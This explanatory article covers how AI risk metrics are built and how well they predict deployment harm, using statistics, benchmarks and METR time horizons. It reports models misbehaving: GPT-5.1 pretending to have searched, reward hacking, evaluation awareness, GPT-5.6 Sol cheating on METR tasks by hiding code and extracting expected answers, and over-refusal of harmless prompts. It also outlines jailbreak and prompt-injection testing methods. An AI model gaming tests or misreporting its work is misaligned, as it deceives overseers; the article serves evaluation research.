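# Risk metrics for opaque AI systems, and how well they predict behaviour in deployment

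## What a risk metric measures, and what it means for one to predict

A risk metric for an AI system is a number or rating that people use to judge how often the system will fail and how much damage its failures will do. Developers consult these metrics before releasing a system, buyers use them to compare products, and regulators base some rules on them. Some metrics are numerical, such as the percentage of test conversations in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Others are qualitative, such as an expert panel's rating of a system's usefulness to a hacker as "moderate" or "high".

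People need these metrics because they cannot work out a modern AI system's behaviour from its design. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) compares the job to a home inspection, in which an inspector arrives after the house is built, runs tests, and reports on its current condition. Assessing a general-purpose AI system is somewhat harder than this comparison suggests, because inspectors know most of the ways houses go wrong, while the AI system receives requests that no test included.

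### Risk, hazard, exposure and severity

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US standards institute NIST, defines it similarly but counts good consequences as well as bad ones.

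Three further terms break risk into parts. A hazard is an event or activity that could cause harm. Exposure is the number of people or conversations the hazard reaches. Severity is how bad the harm is when it happens.

A failure rate is only one part of a risk estimate. When a pharmacy runs a chatbot to answer questions about medicines, the hazard is a wrong answer about a dose. The exposure is the customers who ask about doses and might act on the answer. The severity ranges from an upset stomach to death. Two pharmacies could run the same chatbot with the same error rate and face very different risks if one sells cold remedies to healthy adults and the other supplies thousands of patients on blood thinners.

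### Two kinds of opacity

Part of the difficulty comes from the model, the trained network at the core of the product. A large model has billions or trillions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and information is spread across many of them. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to an output. Interpretability techniques, which are meant to explain a network's internal workings, rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them carelessly.

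The rest of the difficulty comes from everything around the model. A system is the model together with its instructions, tools, memory, safeguards, users and any other AI agents it deals with. Under Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, reprinted in *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission therefore counts an AI agent as a system, since it typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface. The boundary between model and system can matter a good deal. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes how regulators accused Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, of violating privacy. Clearview replied that its algorithm and its database of faces were separate components, which would make the algorithm a neutral model distinct from the data.

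Nobody can list all the ways the parts of a system might interact. An agent with ten tools that takes five steps can call those tools in 100,000 different sequences, not counting variation in what the user types. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings like this, in which developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. As an example of what testing can miss, they cite researchers who got past a model's safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

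Better interpretability would help us understand the network, but it would help much less with the network's interactions with tools and users. Even with a complete account of the pharmacy's model, we would not know what happens when a confused customer asks a question and the drug database returns an out-of-date entry.

### Capability, propensity and safeguard strength

Capability is what a model can do when someone elicits its best performance, while propensity is how often it does something under stated conditions when it is free not to. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the difference as what a system can do versus what it tends to do.

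A system can be capable of doing a task well and still do it badly in some cases. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. A capability test would miss the bias, because the system can produce the best allocation and does so when the problem leaves out age and gender. When the problem includes them, its allocations are unfair or inefficient.

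The two also need different mathematics. In the standard model of capability, the probability that a model succeeds at a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success rises as ability overtakes difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. More ability is always better. Propensities often have a right amount, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves together:

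P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper edges of the band in which the model does well, and A scales the peak of the curve to 1. Their example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the $10, so both do worse on average than someone in between, who takes the 50% chance. Similarly, the pharmacy chatbot will guess at doses if it is too ready to answer, and will turn away a patient with an urgent question if it is too reluctant.

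Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used instructions to shift the tendencies of six families of language models, and predicted behaviour better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. However, they were predicting success on test tasks, not harm after release. Propensity scales are also still coarse. Romero and colleagues had one language model write questions, each aimed at a stated range on a scale from −3 to +3, and had another model judge the range without seeing the label. The judged range matched the stated range exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 questions, and was within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

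Safeguard strength is a third quantity. A safeguard is any measure, inside or outside the model, that should prevent or limit harm, such as training the model to refuse, a filter on its answers, or a pharmacist who checks them. Testers commonly measure safeguard strength by the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts that succeed in making the system misbehave. Against a determined attacker, risk depends mostly on the model's capability and the strength of its safeguards. Propensity matters more when nobody is attacking and the chatbot goes wrong during ordinary work. Someone who measures only one of the three can easily draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

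According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to consider a model's propensities (such as a tendency to invent facts) and affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) as well as its capabilities.

### Five kinds of prediction

Suppose the pharmacy is considering replacing its chatbot, A, with a newer one, B. The question "Will B be safe?" is too vague to check, but the pharmacy could make five more specific forecasts, each of which needs its own evidence.

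| Kind of prediction | Example | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | B gives wrong doses less often than A | Both serve similar customers over the same period, and B's rate is lower; the test also picks the better system in many other pairs |
| Direction of change | Wrong doses will become less common after the switch | The rate in real conversations falls after the switch |
| Rate | B will give about 2 wrong doses per 1,000 conversations | The real rate is close to 2 per 1,000, and forecasts for other failures are about as close |
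| Rare extremes | B will give life-threatening advice less than once in ten million conversations | A very long record of serious cases, with the severity of each |
| New kinds of failure | B will not fail in any way that is missing from the pharmacy's list | A broad search of real conversations, sensitive enough to find unlisted failures, turns up none |

A ranking compares two systems under the same conditions, whereas a forecast of direction compares one period with the next, and customers may change their habits between the two periods.

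A metric can succeed at one kind of prediction and fail at another. If a test estimates a rate of 0.4% for system A and 0.2% for system B, and the real rates are 4% and 2%, the test ranked the systems correctly but underestimated both rates by a factor of ten. Conversely, forecasts that are accurate to within a factor of two cannot reliably rank two systems whose rates differ by a fifth.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI show how to check such forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They predict an unreleased model's failure rates by having it respond to real past conversations. After release, they apply the same measurements to real traffic and check whether their list missed any important type of misbehaviour, whether each known type moved in the direction they forecast, and how close the predicted rates were. They consider the accuracy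 of the rates the most ambitious standard, because a forecaster who gets the rates right will also get the direction right.

Rare, extreme failures are harder to confirm. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a test of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing one, so it would probably find no failures whether or not the danger existed.

Nobody can estimate the rate of a kind of failure they have not yet identified. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, for example, the model began to use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". Forecasts about new failures can still be specific enough to test. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted in advance that no new misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or higher.

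### From a test rate to a deployment rate

The rate forecast is the one people most often want, and the easiest to get wrong by simple multiplication. Suppose the pharmacy runs 10,000 test conversations and a grader, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a failure, marks 20 of them as failures, a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, a million real conversations would produce 2,000 failures. But with only 20 observed failures, chance alone gives that estimate a 95% interval of roughly 1,200 to 3,100.

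Chance is the smaller worry. The step from 0.2% to 2,000 also depends on three conditions: representative conversations, accurate grading and consistent behaviour.

Test conversations are representative if they resemble the real ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 test conversations concerned doses and all 20 failures fell among them, a rate of 2% within that group. If 30% of real customers ask about doses, instead of the 10% in the test, the overall rate rises to 0.6% and the pharmacy should expect 6,000 failures, although the chatbot has not changed. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six have an average performance of 62.5%, but they differ in how they cope with fog and winding roads, so a buyer in a foggy valley would learn very little from the average.

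An accurate grader counts all the real failures and nothing else. When failures are rare, a small grading error has a large effect on the count. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand will produce about ten false alarms in 10,000, which would be half of the twenty. If a grader misses half of the real failures, the true count is double the number it caught. Some failures are especially hard to grade. Williams and colleagues point out that spotting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on reading the model's written reasoning, which may be less legible in future models.

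Behaviour is consistent if the system acts in the test as it will act in use. It may not be consistent if the test used a simulated drug database in place of the live one, or if the operator rewrites the chatbot's instructions a week after launch. The model may also recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

A forecast can be correct even if not all three conditions held, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the pharmacy uses the same faulty grader before and after release, the predicted and observed rates may also agree closely even though both are inaccurate measures of how many customers received bad advice.

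### Construct validity, predictive validity and calibration

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) observes that this is rarely in question for a ruler, because length has a definite metric, but the abstract qualities that AI tests try to measure do not. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A language model could do well on it and still make mistakes with large numbers, so a high score is weaker evidence of mathematical ability than it appears. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 published benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

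A test has predictive validity if its results predict a later outcome outside the test. A medical benchmark has it if models that score higher go on to give patients fewer unsafe answers. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. The benchmark could still have had some value for ranking models if those with lower scores would have done worse.

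Calibration is how closely predicted frequencies match observed ones. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain, but she may still know very little about any particular day. The Brier score, one of the measures that Zhou and colleagues use, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who says "70%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, while one who knows each day's weather in advance scores 0. The pharmacy's 0.2% figure has a similar limitation. If it is well calibrated, it is good enough for deciding how many pharmacists to keep on call, but it doesn't help in deciding which conversations to pass to them.

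## Failure rates from behavioural tests

The pharmacy's 0.2% is a behavioural score. Someone put requests to the system, counted the bad answers and divided by the total. Developers rely heavily on such scores. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on a set of tests that somebody built.

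### How testers build a score

Testers begin by choosing a behaviour and defining it. "Gives bad advice about medicines" is too vague, because two pharmacists could read the same answer and disagree about whether it counts. "States a dose above the maximum on the label" is better, though it ignores doses that are too low to work. Many testers skip the definition. Bean, Hafner and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* and found that about half gave no clear definition of what they set out to measure.

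The next step is to collect prompts, which may come from customer logs, experts or another language model. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the company's warning that results can shift when testers replace multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, or even just reorder the answer options. Customers do not ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so the pharmacy should probably phrase its test questions the way customers do.

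Testers then have to choose the system's instructions, its tools and how many times to run each prompt. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one run and a dangerous one on the next. Testers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Anthropic runs some of its tests with the standard safeguards off, which measures the failure rate of the model alone. That rate may be much higher than the rate for the system that customers use.

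A grader marks each answer, and the testers combine the marks into one number, usually a plain average. An answer that would cause a fatal overdose then counts the same as one that would have a patient take a tablet an hour early. To account for severity, testers have to weight the failures or report the serious ones separately.

### The interval around a rate

If x of n test conversations are failures, the estimated rate is p̂ = x/n, and the textbook 95% confidence interval is

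p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true failure rate. In the pharmacy's test, the chatbot got 20 of the 1,000 dose questions wrong, which gives a failure rate of 2% and an interval from 1.1% to 2.9%. The pharmacy would need four times as many questions to halve the interval's width.

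This formula works badly when failures are few. It can produce a lower limit below zero, and when a test turns up no failures it gives an interval of no width at all, a case that needs its own methods. Wilson's interval is safer for small counts:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the dose questions it gives 1.3% to 3.1%.

Both formulas assume that every conversation is a fresh piece of evidence. Test sets rarely work like that, because testers tend to write one scenario and then reword it many times. Suppose the 1,000 questions cover 50 drugs, with 20 wordings for each. If the chatbot has the wrong maximum for one drug, it may fail all 20 wordings, and the 20 failures would amount to a single mistake. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

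n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of related prompts in each group, and ρ is how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (identical). With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 questions give about as much information as 95 independent ones, and Wilson's interval widens to roughly 0.5% to 7%. Adding more wordings would barely help, because the effective sample can't exceed 100 unless the pharmacy tests more drugs. Repeating the same prompt has the same limitation.

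Published scores often come with no interval of any kind. Bean and colleagues found that surprisingly few benchmarks use statistics to draw their conclusions.

### Grader error and rare behaviour

A confidence interval does not cover the grader's mistakes. If p is the true failure rate, s is the share of real failures that the grader catches and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

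observed rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose a chatbot misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, and the grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. In a million conversations, the grader catches 90 of the 100 real failures and also flags 9,999 harmless answers. The observed rate is about 1.01%, about a hundred times the true rate, and fewer than 1 in 100 flags are real. If an update doubled the true rate, the observed rate would rise only from 1.009% to 1.018%, a change that nobody looking at the score would notice.

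In principle, testers can solve the equation for p and correct the observed rate if they know f very precisely. Suppose people check 1,000 harmless answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged 10. Then f could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, a range many times wider than the 0.01% rate the testers are looking for. A better method is to have people reread everything the grader flagged. This removes the false alarms, but it means reading about 10,000 conversations to find 90 failures. To estimate how many failures the grader missed, people also have to read a random sample of the answers it passed.

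Language models increasingly grade these tests. Such graders may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from the same company, according to Business Standard's summary of Anthropic's recommendations. A grader might pass a harmful answer because it comes with a warning. Errors that affect two systems equally would usually leave their ranking unchanged, but a preference for one company's models would not. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has a test of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Its list of limitations for version 0.5 of the test includes grader error rates that are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

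### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

When testers play the part of an attacker, the score they report is the attack success rate, and it depends on how many attempts they allow. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The same system can therefore look safe or unsafe depending on which figure its developer reports.

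Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the success rate. Suppose 2% of the harmful requests in a test always get through and the other 98% never do. The success rate is then 2% after one attempt and still 2% after 15, because repeating a request never changes the result. But an attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed much more often than the 26% given by the formula.

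The success rate per attempt can be far lower than the share of agents that attackers eventually break. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long public competition in which people attacked AI agents by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent will process. They made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or about 3% of the time. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives the attack success rate across the agents as 100%, because with enough attempts people broke all of them. Zou also reports that 15–50% of attacks work on other models too, so an attack that took thousands of attempts to find may take only one attempt to reuse. Formulas that assume independent attempts don't account for this.

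Failure rates also depend on the length of the conversation. In *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and again with attackers who could adapt over several turns. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns. Cisco sells security products for AI and so has some interest in alarming numbers, but the more useful finding is that the two methods ranked the models differently. A buyer who chose by the single-prompt test could end up with the model that does worse against an attacker who adapts over several turns.

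### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, the company behind the contest, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, two of which illustrate the problems with samples and attempts.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, reports rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Nobody was attacking the models, so these rates measure their own tendency to reward hack.

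Twenty-five scenarios is a small sample, however many times Gray Swan ran each one. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could therefore come from a single scenario, so it is a poor basis for choosing between those models. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is equivalent to about 15 scenarios, which is much harder to attribute to the choice of scenarios.

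The other benchmark measures resistance to prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at 2.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst at 94.3%. iAfrica describes these figures as the share of cases in which a model gave way within 15 attacks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* calls them the probability of compromise "across 15 different attacks", which could also mean the average success rate of a single attack. If the attacks are independent, a single attack on Argon succeeds about 0.16% of the time on the first reading. On the second, the chance that at least one of the 15 succeeds is about 29%. Argon does better than Nemotron on both readings, but estimating how often attackers will succeed requires knowing which one is right.

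Most public safety data comes from developers testing their own models, so an outside tracker is useful even with these limitations. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has also developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies whose models it scores.

### Scoring refusals as well as compliance

A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. Some testers therefore publish two scores, one for complying with harmful requests and one for refusing harmless ones.

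FORTRESS, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, uses pairs of prompts (Knight, Deshpande et al.). Experts wrote 1,010 prompts that try to obtain help with weapons, political violence or crime. Each is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with a request for the crime's history.

Scale AI's *Fortress* gives each harmful prompt its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains usable help. Three language models from different companies answer each question, and the majority decides. If the majority answers yes to two questions out of five, the response scores 40. The risk score is the average over all harmful prompts. A fourth model counts how many harmless prompts the system refused, and the percentage refused is the over-refusal score.

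| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o1 | 19.38 | 5.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025 version) | 54.89 | 1.38 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

These models are older, but they show the trade-off clearly. Of the four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least help with harmful requests, but it also refused a fifth of the harmless ones. A buyer looking only at the risk score would rank it well above o1, though a buyer with many legitimate users in security or medicine might prefer o1.

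The risk score is an average of how harmful the answers were, but it is easy to mistake for a failure rate. A score of 20 could mean that a fifth of the answers were fully harmful and the rest harmless, or that every answer gave a little harmful help. If partial help is useless to an attacker, the first case is much more dangerous. The average also gives a question about fraud the same weight as one about chemical weapons.

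Scale AI reports a margin of error with each score and lets models share a rank. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 (24.37 ± 3.07) and Claude Opus 4 (27.61 ± 3.22) are tied. Overlapping margins are a rough guide to whether two models differ. Both models answered the same prompts, so testers could compare them prompt by prompt, which removes the effect of prompt difficulty and can reveal smaller differences.

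Developers also report scores on risky requests alongside scores on harmless ones. In figures Anthropic published on user well-being, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of clearly risky requests and the later Opus 4.5 to 98.6%, so the failure rate halved from 2.8% to 1.4%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.075%, a small drawback if the test requests resemble real ones.

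### The cost of breaking a safeguard

Attack success rates don't measure how much effort an attacker would need. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried to measure that effort in dollars. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking.

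If testing a candidate attack costs $4 and one candidate in 20 works, an attacker should expect to spend about $80 to find one that works. A safeguard can raise this cost by making each test more expensive or successful attacks rarer.

FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 1,000 attacks randomly assembled by the software, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI puts the cost for those models above $14,200. With the same attacks and conditions, that is at least 50 times the cost for Gemini and more than 200 times the cost for Grok.

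The dollar figures are much less reliable than the ranking. They describe an attacker who uses FAR.AI's software, and they would fall if developers cut the price of access to their models, even if the safeguards stayed the same. FAR.AI notes that a skilled attacker would do better than its headline figures, and that for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The $14,200 figure is only a lower limit for one search method. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models FAR.AI could not break, to help with cyberattacks.

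Time is another possible measure of effort. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although testers eventually broke every system they tried. An attack success rate of 100% both before and after would not have shown that improvement.

To turn a cost into a risk, somebody would still have to estimate how many people want to misuse a model and would pay $58 but not $14,200, and what those people would do instead. FAR.AI argues that an attacker who fails with one model will try another, so public safety depends largely on the weakest models within reach. A developer can therefore make its own model ten times harder to break and reduce the total harm very little.

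### Whether safety scores measure safety

A precise score is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. In an Oxford-led review of AI tests in general, Bean and colleagues found that the vast majority of benchmarks broke with good practice in at least one of the five areas they examined. One common fault is accidentally measuring something extra. If a test requires answers in a strict data format, a model that is bad at the format will appear to be bad at whatever the test was meant to measure. The reviewers suggest testing the formatting separately to see how much of the poor result comes from it.

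General capability is the most troublesome confounder in safety tests. In 2024 Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with models' general capability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after only training a larger model. In some cases the progress would be real, since a chatbot that knows more pharmacology will give fewer wrong doses. But the same knowledge makes it more useful to a poisoner, and a test that mostly tracks capability would miss that added risk.

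The criticism is still current. Conley and Chang write that meta-analyses link the single-prompt attack success rate to increases in capability, not to genuine progress on safety. For jailbreaks, however, Davies found that differences in capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). FAR.AI's results fit better with Davies's, because all four of its models were among the most capable available, yet their safeguards differed enormously. The relationship between capability and safety scores most likely depends on the test. A more capable model may be better at recognising a crude harmful prompt, but resisting a determined attacker takes specific engineering work. Testers can check whether their safety scores track capability by comparing them with a general capability score across many models, and they should probably publish the result.

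Anthropic's recommendations of November 2026 describe two other ways to measure the wrong thing. The first is to treat refusal as safety. In conversations about suicide, a model that refuses every question would do well on a refusal test but leave a person in crisis without help. Anthropic wants testers to score whether the response was appropriate, and to measure unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance. Judging a reply to a distressed person is much harder than spotting a refusal, so Anthropic advises testers to involve experts such as psychologists and biologists, and to check automated graders against human judgement.

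The other mistake is to rely on single prompts. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic in which a user preparing a romance scam asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the user's intention. Anthropic therefore has one model play the user and adapt to the replies of the model under test. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

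Scoring whole conversations is more realistic, but it gives a failure rate per conversation rather than per reply. If errors were independent, a model that goes wrong in 1% of its replies would go wrong at least once in about 10% of ten-reply conversations. Two developers could report 1% and 10% for equally safe models, and longer test conversations would raise the per-conversation rate.

### Comparison under fixed conditions

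In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. For most behavioural scores, the best-supported claim is a comparison: system B failed less often than system A on these prompts, with these settings and this grader.

Comparisons between systems are more reliable than the failure rates themselves because much of the error affects both systems. If the prompts are unusually hard, both scores get worse. As a small example, Knight and colleagues' FORTRESS paper reports risk scores of 14.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 21.69 for o1, 66.29 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 78.05 for DeepSeek R1. The scores on Scale AI's leaderboard are lower, by more than 11 points for Gemini, but the four models are in the same order.

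Experts wrote the FORTRESS prompts to get past safeguards, and nobody knows what share of real users try to do the same. A developer therefore cannot use the risk score to predict how many harmful answers to expect next month, however narrow the score's margin of error. Companies are also difficult to compare when each runs its own tests. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research institute GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models.

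Some evidence suggests that models' rankings on a test can carry over to real use even when their failure rates do not. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which certain models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated their failure rates. However, models that scored better on the test tended to do better in production. The study covers one kind of behaviour and is a developer's account of its own models, but most benchmarks lack such a comparison with production.

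Test conditions are also hard to keep fixed for long. Bean and colleagues consider it basically inevitable that test questions will end up in training data, and a model that has seen the questions may do well without being any safer. Testers can write new prompts, as Anthropic recommends, but they then have to rerun older models on the new set, because otherwise a change in the score could come from the prompts rather than the models.

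## Capability scores, and whether they foretell real effects

Behavioural tests measure how often a model does something harmful, while capability tests measure whether it can. A model that cannot plan a cyberattack will not carry one out, no matter how determined its user is, so a low enough capability score would make the other measurements unnecessary.

METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used this reasoning when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It focused on capability because it considers capability a more important limit than tendencies on the risk of people losing control of current models, though it expects tendencies to matter more as models improve. Many companies also base their safety policies on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards.

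A model can't cause a harm it isn't capable of, but a high capability score doesn't mean the harm will happen. A low score rules the harm out only if the testers found everything the model can do, and a test gives just a lower bound on ability.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's best-known capability score is the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is how long a skilled person would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

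METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer. METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR mostly uses experts' estimates.

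The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve as

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function. It is the standard model of capability again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. Rearranging it gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability p:

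t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of eight hours. If β is 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, their 80% horizons are two hours and 30 minutes, respectively. If the curves held to 99% success, the horizon would be about five minutes for the first model and three seconds for the second. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

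The success rate that matters depends on the harm. A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again after each failure. A pharmacy chatbot that answers questions about doses needs a rate far above 80%, and the 50% horizon is a poor guide to whether it can reach that.

A time horizon describes how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length decided most of the outcomes.

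The tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and software can check the results. METR compares the people it times to new hires, who lack the background knowledge of someone familiar with the project. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so an eight-hour horizon in software is very weak evidence about legal or medical work.

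### How far the method moves the result

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizon estimates. Because of this uncertainty, the true horizon could often be anywhere from half to double the estimate. Related tasks raise the same problem as the pharmacy's 20 wordings of each question, so METR sorts its tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

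The shape of the fitted curve can make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the model's record so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallow, and a shallower curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

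Other choices matter about as much. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. The human times are also noisy, since only about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

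Reasonable changes to the method generally leave a model's time-horizon estimate inside METR's published interval, which is very wide. They affect the strongest models most, because few of the tasks are hard enough to show where those models start to fail. None of these changes would erase a rise from a few minutes to several hours, but some would erase a gap between 9 and 12 hours. Time horizons are therefore much better at ranking models from different years than models released around the same time.

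### How GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating changed its score

Grading rules can matter even more than the curve. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

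| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

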